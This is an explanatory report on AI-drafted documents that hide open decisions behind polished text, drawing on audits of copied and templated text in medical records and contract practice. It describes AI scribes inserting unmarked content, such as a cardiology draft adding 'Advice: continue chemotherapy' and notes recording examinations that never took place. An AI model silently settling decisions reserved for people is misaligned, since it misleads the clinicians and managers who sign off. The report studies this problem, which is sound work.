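# AI-drafted documents that look finished and hide where human judgment is needed

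## How a document can look finished while decisions are still open

AI assistants built on large language models, which write by predicting likely text, can turn a one-line request into a complete policy, contract or medical note. Besides facts, these documents contain choices, such as a fee, a deadline or who may grant exceptions. If the user has not made a choice that the document needs, the assistant can ask about it, leave a blank or write something plausible. An unmarked plausible sentence looks the same as one somebody thought about. Clinicians and lawyers had a similar problem long before AI because they build new notes and contracts from old ones.

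Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks an AI assistant for "a record retention policy" and gets back three clean pages. The assistant supplied everything beyond those four words, only some of which needed human judgment.

| Text in the draft | What it settles | Who has to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "The clinic keeps adult records for ten years after the last visit." | The retention period | The clinic's owners, within state law |
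| "The practice manager may approve exceptions." | Who can depart from the rule | The owners |
| "After a dispute ends, the practice manager may destroy the records." | When it is safe to destroy evidence, and on whose word | A physician, with advice from a lawyer or the insurer |
| Numbered headings, the date format, a title block | Nothing of consequence | Nobody |

The retention period is an *open decision*, a choice the document needs but the person responsible has not yet made. The manager can look up part of the answer, but the American Academy of Pediatrics warns that no single federal or state law fixes the period in every case, so a practice has to piece it together from statutes, regulations, court decisions and medical board statements. Health Data Management's *How to craft an effective record retention policy* compares the rules and recommendations for Oklahoma. The federal rule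 for hospitals was five years. The state rule was five years after the patient's last visit or three years after death. AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, recommended ten years for adults. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, set no number and left the period to depend, within the law, on the record's use and the hospital's own policy, so a hospital writing that policy would not find the period there.

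The line about disputes contains a *reserved decision*, an open decision that a particular person or body must make because of their authority or duty, even if the draft's guess is good. Under guidance from the American Academy of Ophthalmology, a physician should approve any destruction of records, and the insurer or an assigned attorney should also advise where an incident could lead to a lawsuit. In the clinic's draft, the practice manager decides instead, and the sentence reads as smoothly as the one about date formats.

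The ten-year line is a *silent fill*, text that settles an open decision without marking it as open. The model could have added a highlighted note beside it ("assumed; owners to confirm, state minimum is five"). That would have made it a *flagged fill*, which settles the point provisionally and marks it as an assumption. Or the model could have left a *visible gap*: "The clinic keeps adult records for [owners to decide] years." Filling a gap takes the reader time, so whether one is worth leaving depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

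A flag on a detail the AI filled in is useful because it points the reader to one line and one question, which a general warning at the top of the page doesn't do. One respondent to a workplace survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), complained about colleagues who send AI text with a request to check its accuracy, and called this "subcontracting the work to ME".

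*Finish* is the set of surface features that make a text look complete: fluent prose, full formatting, no blanks and a confident tone. Another respondent in the same survey described a polished draft whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". *Sign-off* is the act of approving a document, with or without a real review. If the clinic's medical director reads the ten-year line, knows she could choose five years and keeps ten, the clinic has made a decision and the silent fill has done no harm. If she only checks the layout before signing, the clinic has a policy that nobody decided on, but the signed document is identical in both cases.

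That second outcome can happen even with a careful director. People tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves (automation bias), and professionals have habits from before AI. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, write that specialists like themselves tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and that they found this unsafe with AI drafts.

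A short request like the manager's is sometimes a decision to accept whatever is standard. But people can only delegate choices that are theirs to make, and the physician's approval was not the manager's to delegate. A manager who believes the law fixes the number hasn't delegated that choice either, because they don't know there is one.

### Four faults

Silent fills are easy to confuse with other things that go wrong in drafts, and the remedies differ.

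An *invented fact* is a false statement with no basis. The clinic's draft would contain one if it read "HIPAA requires the clinic to keep medical records for ten years." HIPAA is the federal health privacy law, and its privacy rule has no retention requirement for medical records, according to the US health department (HHS). Invented facts can be worse in clinical notes. *Beyond human ears* describes AI systems documenting examinations that never took place.

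An *omission* is something that belongs in the document but is missing. An example would be the lack of a separate clause for children in a policy that keeps every patient's records for ten years. The American Academy of Pediatrics calculates that a practice needs to keep newborn records for at least 20 years in a state where the two-year limit on lawsuits starts only when the patient turns 18.

*Stale text* was correct when it was written but no longer is. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) checked copied passages in intensive care notes against orders and test results. In one note, the copied text still reported that a patient's oxygen measure had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug. By then the measure had fallen and the team had restarted the drug.

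Suppose somebody corrects the clinic's policy so that it cites the right statute, covers children and names people who still work there. It now reads, "State law requires at least five years. The clinic keeps adult records for ten." The first sentence is true, and the second becomes true when the clinic starts to follow it, so a fact-checker who knew the law perfectly would find nothing to correct. But the policy still contains *a choice nobody made*. Keeping records for ten years instead of five means more storage and more old records to protect, in exchange for a better defense if a former patient sues, and nobody at the clinic has weighed one against the other.

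Experiments also show that this fault is separate from false statements. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The team removed scope limits, technical terms or stated preferences from research questions, then scored each answer against the original, complete question. The agents answered a somewhat different question and met the asker's needs significantly less well. But in the two agents whose citations the team could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not fall significantly. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports a larger gap for agents carrying out tasks. When the constraints were missing or vague, the agents completed only 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points.

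In both cases the experimenters already had the withheld answer and could score against it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a problem as underspecified when more than one answer is still consistent with all the information the model has. For most of its problems, the model can query an "oracle", a program that returns the missing value. The clinic's request is underspecified in this sense, since five, seven and ten years all fit it. But no oracle can return the value because the owners haven't chosen it yet, and they may need a week and a call to their insurer to do so.

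Safety reviews of AI-drafted notes do not necessarily check for decisions that nobody has made. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. A physician who found such a decision would have had to record it under one of those four categories or leave it unrecorded.

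### How text gets in without a decision

The simplest way this happens is through a template, which inserts prewritten text when a clinician selects it in the electronic health record (EHR, the software in which clinicians write and keep patients' notes). At the Veterans Affairs clinics studied in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, templates could add generic wording for physical examination findings, or import a patient's recorded problems, medications and recent laboratory results. If the generic wording covers a part of the body that the clinician did not examine, the note will include a finding for it until somebody deletes it. Sometimes the software inserts text without the clinician selecting it. *Reducing Preventive-to-E/M Code Conversion Using a Diagnosis-Triggered Documentation Template* describes a family medicine clinic where the software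 adds a passage to the note if one of the diagnoses for the visit is "annual physical examination".

With copy-forward, a clinician opens an earlier note as today's draft, updates what has changed and signs it. Keeping a sentence takes no effort, so anything the clinician forgets to consider stays in the note as a current statement. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025) admitted to forgetting such updates, especially in hectic settings. In the unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, resident physicians typed or dictated only 16% of the text in their notes.

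Lawyers similarly take the contract from an earlier deal, change the parties, price and dates, and keep the other clauses. *The Form Knows Best* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, 2025), which draws on more than 170 interviews with senior deal lawyers, concludes that many provisions are better understood as historical artifacts than as bargains. Ken Adams, a drafting specialist who also develops commercial templates, argues in *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else* (Adams Drafting) that lawyers have copied "on faith" for so long that whoever works on a given contract probably cannot explain some part of it.

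West (2025) points out in *The Form Doesn't Know Anything* that merger negotiations often push lawyers to keep their comments on the form to a minimum. A lawyer may therefore notice a poor clause and deliberately leave it alone, and a reader can't tell that decision from neglect by looking at the page.

An ambient scribe is an AI system that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) breaks the process into stages. A microphone captures the sound, and the device turns it into numbers. Speech recognition software converts those numbers into the most likely words and may label who spoke. A language model then writes a note from the transcript, following instructions about the format, and the clinician reviews it. Each stage works only from the output of the one before, so an early mistake carries through to the note.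 The language model can also add material that isn't in the transcript, and Kuhn lists "overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns" among the risks.

Meijer and de Jong found an example in their cardiology clinic. After a patient described a history of cancer, the AI scribe's draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". That advice was outside the cardiologist's remit, and the scribe had added it without marking it as a decision for a person to make.

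In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with the translation, but according to the study, such wording may imply an explicit assessment that the clinician never made.

A general assistant has only the user's request to work from, without a transcript. It predicts a likely next piece of text, adds it and repeats. A title like "Record Retention Policy" is likely to be followed by a purpose section, then definitions, then a schedule, and the phrase "for a period of" is likely to be followed by a number. Published policies seldom contain blanks, so the model is probably unlikely to leave one unless the developer has trained it to or the user asks for it.

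These guesses are often good. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested six models on 119 recent commercial contracts, each with one clause hidden. Given the remaining text, a short scenario and four possible answers, the models picked the term the parties had agreed to 87% of the time. They were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal default, and 59.8% of the time when the parties had departed from it. Arbel and Hoffman treat this split as suggestive because they used a model to sort the clauses. On five contracts all six models were wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer.

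This is about the strongest case for silent fills, since the usual term is usually what people want. It also shows that they fail when a clinic or company has a reason to want something unusual. The parties to those contracts had already decided what they wanted, so there was a decision to recover.

Asking the model again does little to reveal which decisions are still open. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that when short programming tasks left out details, ten attempts produced programs that were indistinguishable in meaning on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. A manager who requests the policy ten times and sees "ten years" each time has learned what the model typically writes, but may mistake it for a settled decision.

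The assistant could ask first. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Many turns need no question, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents should have asked but didn't. However, users interrupted or pushed back on roughly half of all turns.

### What AI changes

Old boilerplate is often easy to spot. A contract has the previous client's name in clause 14, or a note repeats last week's paragraph word for word. A policy template from the internet has "[CLINIC NAME]" at the top and a blank before "years", and the blank shows the manager that there is a number to decide. An AI assistant helpfully fills in the clinic's name, but it also fills in the number of years, which removes the sign that the manager needs to choose it.

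AI-drafted text is new and fits the case, which can be a real improvement. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted emergency department notes, which may make them more specific to the visit. The study did not check whether the notes were accurate or complete, and it warns against treating specificity as quality. New text also makes undecided passages harder to spot, because there is no earlier copy to match them against. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes a similar problem in science, where a rough draft used to give readers some idea of how much effort had gone into the work and uniform polish now removes that clue.

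Software can also keep choices visible. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents a programming assistant that asks the programmer about design choices and stores the answers in a separate, editable record. Few policies or contracts come with such a record.

### Kinds of evidence

Whether a sentence is a decision or a silent fill depends on what people knew and did, so nobody can tell from the page alone. Researchers study this indirectly. Audits of medical records can count copied text and compare it with orders and test results, which reveals errors but not what the clinician was thinking when a sentence stayed in. Contract studies trace clauses from deal to deal and add interviews, though West's point about deliberate silence applies to all of them. Planted-error studies put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. They give the clearest measure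 of review, but it is much easier to plant a wrong dose than a choice nobody made.

Data from daily use show how much people edit AI drafts, but a draft may go unedited because it is good or because nobody read it. Reported cases of AI-drafted laws and policies show what can happen, but not how often. Systems that leave blanks on purpose make it possible to observe what people do with them. In tests of the models, researchers withhold information and record whether the model detects that it is missing. *In With the Old* (2026), for instance, tested whether a model's follow-up questions were enough to identify what a legal document lacked. Such tests can precisely measure how a particular model does on a particular task, but their results soon go out of date.

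## Audits of medical records: copied and templated text, its errors and its harms

Researchers have audited copied and prewritten text in medical records for more than twenty years. Most of these audits count repeated words or wrong facts, and few look specifically for choices left undecided. They are most relevant here when the copied text is a diagnosis or a plan, because copying yesterday's plan makes today's treatment look decided even if nobody reconsidered it.

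### How much text clinicians copy

In *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017) reviewed 51 publications and concluded that 66% to 90% of clinicians routinely copy and paste. The two figures come from surveys that asked different groups different questions. In one, 90% of physicians used copy and paste at all when writing daily hospital notes electronically, and 78% did so most of the time or almost always. In the other, 66% of medical students at Northwestern University copied their own earlier notes frequently or nearly always. In a survey of 143 dermatology residents, 83% admitted to copying another author's account of a patient's history without confirming its accuracy.

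Results vary much more among studies of the notes themselves. One team found copied material in 10.8% of 239 outpatient notes, while another found it in 82% of intensive care notes written by residents (physicians in specialist training). Some of this variation comes from how the studies defined copying. One group counted a passage as copied only if it had at least 40 identical words in a row, another required a fifth of the note to match other documents, and a few published no definition.

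Copying doesn't have to mean inattention. In an early study of 60 hospital patients that Tsou and colleagues describe, nearly 20% of the notes contained copied material, but the writers substantially edited almost nine in ten of those. They carried only 6 of 372 notes forward unchanged. A few people can also do most of the copying. In a Veterans Affairs health system, about 4% of note writers did more than 80% of the copying of physical examinations.

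Newer software allows finer measurement. Epic, a widely used EHR, records whether each character in a note was typed, copied or automatically imported. Michael Wang and colleagues used this feature on 23,630 hospital notes written at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), over eight months in 2016. Miller's *Copy, paste, repeat* gives their published result as 18% typed, 46% copied and 36% imported. The team's conference abstract, *How Original*, gives averages of 50% copied and 33% imported for the same number of notes. Grattan and colleagues used the same kind of data for an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon.

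| Notes | Typed or dictated | Copied | Template or import |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF hospital notes, 2016 | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Portland residents, 2017 | 18% | 42% | 36% |
| Portland residents, 2022 | 9% | 56% | 33% |
| Portland attending physicians, 2017–2022 | 26% | 17% | 57% |

(Not every row adds up to 100%.)

The last column combines laboratory values that the computer transfers from the laboratory system with prewritten wording about normal examinations. The laboratory values are probably right, but the prewritten wording is right only if somebody did the examination and found nothing wrong. The character counts can't separate the two, so a high share of imported text is not in itself a sign of unsupported statements.

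*How Original* uses hand-entered text to measure how much active thought a clinician put into the note. That seems reasonable for comparing large groups of notes, but it is unreliable for a single sentence, because the software counts a line as copied even if a physician reread it, checked it and decided to keep it.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all the notes that the University of Pennsylvania's health system produced for adult patients from 2015 to 2020, about 104 million notes and 33 billion words. A program marked any run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the words were duplicates. Of the duplicated text, 45.9% came from a note by a different author, although some of that may be template wording that both authors used.

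The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of the rise may come from the method, because the collection started in January 2015. A sentence copied from a 2014 note would presumably have counted as new, making the first years look more original than they were. The hospitals also changed their inpatient software after 2017. But the growth is probably real, because the Portland figures, which don't depend on finding the earlier note, rose over a similar period.

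### Errors in the copied text

Grattan and colleagues selected 180 residents' notes from 2022 and checked the copied text in 173 of them for errors. A reviewer masked the rest of each note and compared the copied text with the orders, medication records, test results and imaging reports of the previous 24 hours. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

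Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as leaving an antibiotic the patient was receiving out of the plan. Another 28% were statements that contradicted the record. According to one note, the team was withholding quetiapine, an antipsychotic, but the patient was still getting it. In another, the resident had carried forward "No new imaging" from two days earlier, although the patient had since had two X-ray studies. The remaining 11% were statements that had once been accurate but were now outdated.

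Of the 521 errors, 450 were in the assessment and plan, where the physician records what is wrong with the patient and what to do about it. This is also where a copied sentence is most likely to replace a decision. A respondent in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives*, a study of hospital staff's views on their record system, complained that "Copy and paste replacing documentation of clinical reasoning is rife".

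The team found a discrepancy in 86% of notes but did not study whether the errors mattered clinically, so the figure doesn't show how many notes were dangerous. Only one person reviewed the notes. The typed text was masked, so the reviewer might have counted a treatment as missing when the resident had typed it in separately. The study also has no matching count of errors in typed text, so it can't show that copying produces more errors than typing. In this sample, notes with more copied text did not have more omissions or contradictions. They did have more stale statements, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

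In 76% of the same notes, the physical examination contained copied text, and in 10% the whole examination came from another author. This copying is harder to justify, because the examination section is supposed to record what a clinician saw, heard and felt that day. A resident could have examined the patient, agreed with all of a colleague's findings and pasted them in, but nobody can tell from the record whether that happened.

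### Examinations that observers did not see

Checking whether a note matches what the physician did requires observing the visit. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers shadowed resident physicians in two emergency departments. The residents believed the study was about how they spent their time. The observers audio-recorded each visit and marked every examination maneuver on a checklist, and researchers who had not seen those data extracted what the residents had documented in their notes. The final data cover 9 residents and 180 patients.

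The team checked two parts of the note, the review of systems and the physical examination. The review of systems lists the symptoms the physician asked about, grouped by body system (heart, lungs, skin and so on). The residents typically documented 14 systems, and the recordings typically supported 5. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of all documented systems. For the physical examination, the team counted only statements that implied a visible action, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope. Observers confirmed 760 of these 1,429 statements (53.2%).

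The unconfirmed examinations followed a pattern:

| Reason for the visit | Unconfirmed ear, nose and throat exams | Unconfirmed heart and lung exams | Unconfirmed abdominal or genitourinary exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary symptoms | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

The residents nearly always examined the part of the body that the patient had come about. For a patient with stomach pain, not looking in the ears was probably sensible. But the note recorded a normal ear exam that no observer could confirm, and a physician who later needed to know about that patient's ears would have found that result. In this report's terms, the sentence about the ears is an invented fact, and it also hides the resident's decision not to examine them.

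Berdahl and colleagues name automatically inserted text as a likely reason for these discrepancies, but they could not separate its effect from those of copying, checkboxes, human scribes or the delay before the physician wrote the note. They came closest with one stock sentence, a statement that all other body systems were negative, which residents used in 97 of 177 notes. The team took it to mean all 14 systems. Physicians who used it had discussed a median of 5 systems with the patient, and those who listed every system individually had discussed 4. The sentence therefore added many claims to the note, although the conversations covered about as many systems. When the team ignored the sentence and counted only the systems that residents had named, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of them. Observers confirmed a similar share of the examined systems in visits with a human scribe (53.6%) and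 without one (52.8%).

The study is small, and all the residents came from one training program. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, although they had scored above 97% on a video test. The observers could have missed a subtle maneuver or one done while they were out of the room. The attending physicians also signed the notes, and observers following a resident may not have seen what the attending did. On the other hand, the team resolved doubtful cases in the residents' favor, and 3 of the original 12 physicians withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. Even if the true figure for examinations were 70% instead of 53%, a reader could not rely on any one line about a body part unrelated to the complaint.

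Billing rules explain some of the excess. In 1995 the US Medicare agency began tying payment to documentation, and the number of body systems a physician reviewed and examined helped determine the bill. Newer rules, in force for office visits since 2021, require only what is relevant. PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* reports that notes in one leading EHR still kept getting longer after the change, while the time spent on them fell somewhat.

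*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study in Veterans Affairs clinics, suggests that readers are unlikely to notice such passages. It compared notes with video recordings of 49 visits. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the reviewers could not verify. These were not necessarily false, since a clinician may know things from an earlier visit or a phone call. The notes also left out most of the issues that patients had raised. Yet they scored above 4 out of 5 on every item assessed except thoroughness on a standard rating scale for note quality.

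### One study and two figures for harm

Errors in notes matter most if they lead to worse care. Only two of the studies that Tsou and colleagues reviewed connected copying with clinical outcomes, and later writers have quoted one of them in two incompatible ways.

Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013), in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, searched for missed diagnoses at two large US health systems in 2006 and 2007. A computer query found primary care visits after which the patient had an unplanned hospital stay or came back for more care within 14 days. Physicians read all of those records and a random sample from other visits. They counted an error if the first visit had already produced enough information to reach or pursue the right diagnosis, and they found 190 errors.

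Tsou and colleagues report that copying contributed to 2.6% of errors. Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, puts the share at more than 35%. Dean's essay appeared on the patient safety website of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US federal agency, which gives the higher figure some authority.

Both numbers come from one sentence in the original paper. In 7.4% of the 190 cases, the clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. In 35.7% of those cases, copying mistakes contributed to the error. The paper gives only the percentages, which fit 14 cases with copied notes and 5 in which copying mistakes contributed to the error.

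| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the note contained copied text, how often did a copying mistake contribute to the diagnostic error? | 5 of 14 | 35.7% |
| How often did a copying mistake contribute to any of the diagnostic errors? | 5 of 190 | 2.6% |

Dean applied the result of the first calculation, 35.7%, to all 190 errors. The correct figure for all of them is 2.6%. Wang and colleagues also cited 35.7%, but in the passage Miller quotes, they correctly limited it to patients whose charts had copied notes.

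The smaller number rests on five cases, and one more or one fewer would move the 35.7% by seven percentage points. A single reviewer judged what had contributed to each error. When a second reviewer rechecked a tenth of the cases to see where the diagnostic process had broken down, the two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Singh and colleagues did not report how often clinicians had copied text in visits without an error, so readers cannot tell whether copying made a missed diagnosis more likely. The result is therefore too weak to support the "causative link" that Tsou and colleagues describe.

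This evidence is also old. Only 7.4% of the notes contained pasted progress notes, whereas all 173 Portland notes from 2022 contained copied text. If copying mistakes still contributed to a third of the errors in notes with copied text, they would now play a part in far more errors overall. But today's copied passages may be of a different kind, and a rate based on 14 cases is a poor basis for such a projection. Missing reasoning was far more common than pasted text in the older records, where 81.1% of the 190 cases had no list of alternative diagnoses in the note.

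The other study, by Turchin and colleagues, concerned patients with diabetes whose physicians had recorded advice on diet, exercise or weight. As Tsou and colleagues summarize it, each additional monthly counseling session that a physician described in fresh words was associated with patients reaching their blood sugar target at 4.35 times the rate. Sessions recorded in a sentence identical to the one in the previous note had no such association. Some of the copied counseling may never have happened, or physicians who write a new sentence each time may be better counselors or have patients with more to discuss. Whatever the reason, a reader could learn little from the copied sentence about whether the patient had received useful advice.

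### What happened in individual cases

Case reports show how a copied sentence affects care, but not how often this happens. PSNet describes a 38-year-old man who arrived at a hospital with altered mental status after a motorcycle crash.

1. On day 2 the trauma team ordered a scan of his brain, and spine specialists asked for images of his spine.
2. The scans took place on day 6. They showed no injury to the brain, vertebrae or ligaments, but the radiologist noted a minimal amount of blood or fluid near the spinal cord in the neck, which was not pressing on the cord. None of the physicians' progress notes mentioned this.
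3. From day 5 to day 10, the team's notes contained the same physical examination every day, which the software had filled in from an earlier note. It included the phrase "moves all extremities".
4. On day 7 a nurse recorded that the patient pulled his legs away from a stimulus. On day 8 he did not.
5. On day 9 a nurse wrote that he could not move either leg and added "team aware".
6. On day 13 he had another scan. A large collection of blood was now compressing the spinal cord in his neck.
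7. Surgeons operated immediately, but six months later he was still almost completely paralyzed below the neck injury.

For at least two days, the physicians' notes described movement that the nurses' notes ruled out. Whether the copied phrase delayed the second scan is less certain. Scott MacDonald, a physician who wrote the commentary on the case, considers several explanations. The team may not have examined the patient, or it may have known about the paralysis and kept pasting the old findings. The nurse may have told a different team, or nobody. Physicians also find nursing notes hard to access, and in a study he cites, attending physicians and residents opened fewer than 20% of them. There were several failures in this case, and the copied examination was the one that made the record look reassuring.

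Tsou and colleagues collected cases in which clinicians copied a plan from earlier notes. One patient, who was undergoing chemotherapy and had a previous blood clot in the lung, was admitted with diarrhea and dehydration. The admission note included a plan to give heparin to prevent another clot, but nobody ordered the drug. After the patient moved to a different service, clinicians copied the plan for five days, presumably assuming the patient was receiving heparin. Shortly after going home, the patient had a new clot in the lung.

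In another case, an emergency department told a man with a newly found heart rhythm disorder to see his primary care physician for a stress test. The physician failed to diagnose heart disease and copied the same assessment and plan into the notes for 12 visits over two years. The man died of a heart attack, and the physician was liable for the death.

These two cases are closer to a silent fill than most of what the audits count. At each visit, a physician has to decide whether a patient needs heparin that day, or a stress test after a year without one. The copied plan made it look as if somebody had just made that decision. A fact-checker could have caught the missing heparin by looking at the orders. In the heart case, the physician needed to think through the assessment again, and there may have been no false statement for a fact-checker to catch.

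Tsou and colleagues also analyzed 12 reports of copying problems that healthcare providers had submitted to ECRI, a patient safety organization, between 2013 and 2015. None described a serious injury. A nurse who routinely copied details from one order to the next labeled two biopsy samples "left" when one came from the right. Staff put laboratory results and a report on blood vessels into the wrong patients' charts, and a message to one patient contained text from another's record. In a case that bore more directly on clinical decisions, a consultant had pasted inaccurate material from the primary team's notes, combined it with new information and arrived at a different diagnosis and treatment.

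Two of the 12 incidents are weak evidence against copying. In one, a pharmacy printed a wrong label because the pharmacist forgot to paste in the new instructions. In the other, staff used copying to move a report to the right chart after an X-ray mix-up. Reporting was voluntary and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported, so the 12 cases show what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often. Providers also can't report copying unless they recognize that it played a part, and a wrong label is much easier to recognize than a plan that nobody reconsidered.

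### Reasons to keep copying and templates

Most clinicians want to keep these tools. In the physician survey behind the 90% figure, 82% said copying should continue, and nearly 80% said it had improved the documentation of a patient's whole hospital stay. Only 25% thought it made notes more likely to lead to a mistake in patient care. These physicians have an interest in copying because it saves them time, but some of their reasons are good. Retyping a long medication list also introduces errors. Copied notes can also be more complete and make it easier to follow how the physicians' thinking developed.

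Steinkamp and colleagues describe duplication as a rational response to badly designed software. An EHR requires a new document for every visit and every author, yet many facts about a patient stay true for years. If physicians stopped carrying those facts forward, the next reader would have to hunt for them. The team counted how many notes a reader needs to open to find 500 new words. It took about ten telephone notes, which contain little copied text, but less than one of the long notes that physicians write when they admit a patient. They warn that simply banning copying would replace repetition with scattered information.

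Templates can also prevent omissions by prompting for things people forget. *Adherence to Evidence-Based Guidelines and Implications When Designing Electronic Documentation* audited urinary catheter records at two hospitals, only one of which had an electronic template for them. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the audit checked whether each item was present, not whether it was correct.

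| Item in the record | Hospital with a template | Hospital without one |
|---|---|---|
| Date of insertion | 54% | 35% |
| Name of the person who inserted it | 44% | 12% |
| Volume of fluid in the balloon | 36% | 7% |
| Planned date for removal | 11% | 4% |

The planned removal date is the only item in this table that requires a decision about the future. It was also the one that staff recorded least often in both hospitals, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. So a template that asks for information can help people record what they already know, but it doesn't make the decision for them. A template that fills in normal findings by itself works quite differently, because the line is complete before anyone has thought about it. (Fields that software forces people to complete raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

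The systematic review *Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department* also lists templates among the promising ways to make notes more accurate and complete. Other promising methods were audits with feedback to physicians, medication list checks by pharmacists, and multi-part education programs.

Tsou and colleagues reviewed the evidence on harm and describe it as limited in quantity and quality. Dean, who also reviewed it and wants much stricter oversight of copying, suggests that physicians may be complacent because nobody has convinced them that copying hurts patients. It appears that copying very often puts wrong or unsupported statements into notes and that these sometimes contribute to serious harm, but how often they do so is unknown.

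### Marking copied text and showing its source

The ECRI working group behind Tsou and colleagues' review made four recommendations in 2016. Two were that EHRs should make copied material easy to identify and keep its origin readily available. The software could, for example, show copied text in another color, or display the original author and date when the reader points at a passage. The other two were that healthcare organizations should train their staff and regularly monitor how they copy.

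Coloring copied text resembles a flagged fill, but it gives the reader less information. It shows that a passage came from somewhere else, but not whether the passage is out of date or contains a decision. In a note like the Portland residents', the color would cover more than half the text, so it would hardly direct anyone's attention. Showing the source of an individual sentence is more useful. A physician who sees that "moves all extremities" dates from five days ago has a reason to check the patient's legs.

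Tsou and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence of how marking copied text works in practice. Several organizations told the group that their systems slowed down significantly after they introduced marking. Multiple fonts and colors can make a note harder to read, and some software has mistaken dictated text for copied text. None of this evidence shows whether clinicians correct more errors when they can see what is copied, which is the main question.

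*Copy-paste use in EHRs cited for safety concerns*, in Health Data Management, summarizes a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ECRI of physicians and nurses who used the military's EHR. The clinicians said that people commonly forget to review and edit what they paste, probably because of frequent interruptions and poor editing tools. NIST recommended banning copying for dates and for entries in blood bank systems. It also wanted EHRs to be able to confirm that the provider had read and edited the copied information. Software can log a click or a changed word, but a click only records a sign-off, and requiring an edit would make little sense where the copied sentence is correct.

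These recommendations don't remove the work of checking, and MacDonald points out in the PSNet commentary that reviewing a block of pasted text can take more time and mental effort than documenting the current examination from scratch. A busy clinician who pastes text therefore saves time mainly by not reviewing it properly. MacDonald suggests inserting small pieces of text deliberately, such as a phrase for a normal lung examination, instead of pasting a complete examination. The clinician then has to choose each statement, and so makes some of the decisions that are skipped when pasting a whole block.

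Evidence is stronger for changing how notes are produced than for marking text afterward. Grattan and colleagues cite a project in which residents' notes became less bloated after they received training and a template designed to limit automatic text. They also cite research that found restricting copy and paste reduced hospital readmissions, but they add that bans have not been a lasting way to curb copying. Both results are worthwhile, but neither shows whether the physicians reconsidered more of their plans.

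Hospitals have been slow to use the tools they already have for tracking copied text. The Joint Commission's *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs* advises them to monitor copying and review every case of potential misuse. In 2018 Dean noted that Epic could already identify the source of every character, but Dean knew of very few organizations that used this systematically to teach clinicians. Eight years later, Grattan and colleagues were still proposing that hospitals show clinicians how much of their own notes is copied.

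### From copied text to generated text

Several of these findings should apply to AI drafts too, because they don't depend on whether the text came from a colleague, a template or a language model. Clinicians tend to leave default text in place, especially when it covers something they aren't focusing on, like the ears of a patient with stomach pain. Checking a finished passage can take as long as writing a new one, and a well-organized note can get good ratings even though much of it can't be verified.

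The methods for finding copied text carry over much less well to AI drafts, because nearly all the audits match a passage to its source. Steinkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their program catches only exact copies, not summaries or paraphrases. If an AI system rewrote "moves all extremities" from an old note as "spontaneous movement in all four limbs", the statement would be just as stale, but the program would count it as new text. A hospital that switched from copying to AI drafting could therefore report a large fall in duplication while the same outdated findings and plans stayed in its notes.

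A model that reworded copied text would also remove the word-for-word repetition that can warn a reader. If a model had reworded the trauma patient's examination each morning, the six entries would have looked like separate observations.

Readers can also trace copied text to its source. Somebody wrote the sentence about heparin for that patient on a particular day, and a careful colleague could have looked up the note, checked the orders or called the author. Even for template wording, someone at the hospital is responsible and can explain or change it. A sentence generated by a language model often has no such source. Software can label it as AI-written, much as Epic labels copied characters, but the label doesn't show what the sentence is based on. An ambient scribe's draft can at least be compared with a recording, if the clinic keeps one. If a general assistant writes "ten years" into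 a retention policy, there may be no earlier document to consult and no person who chose the number.

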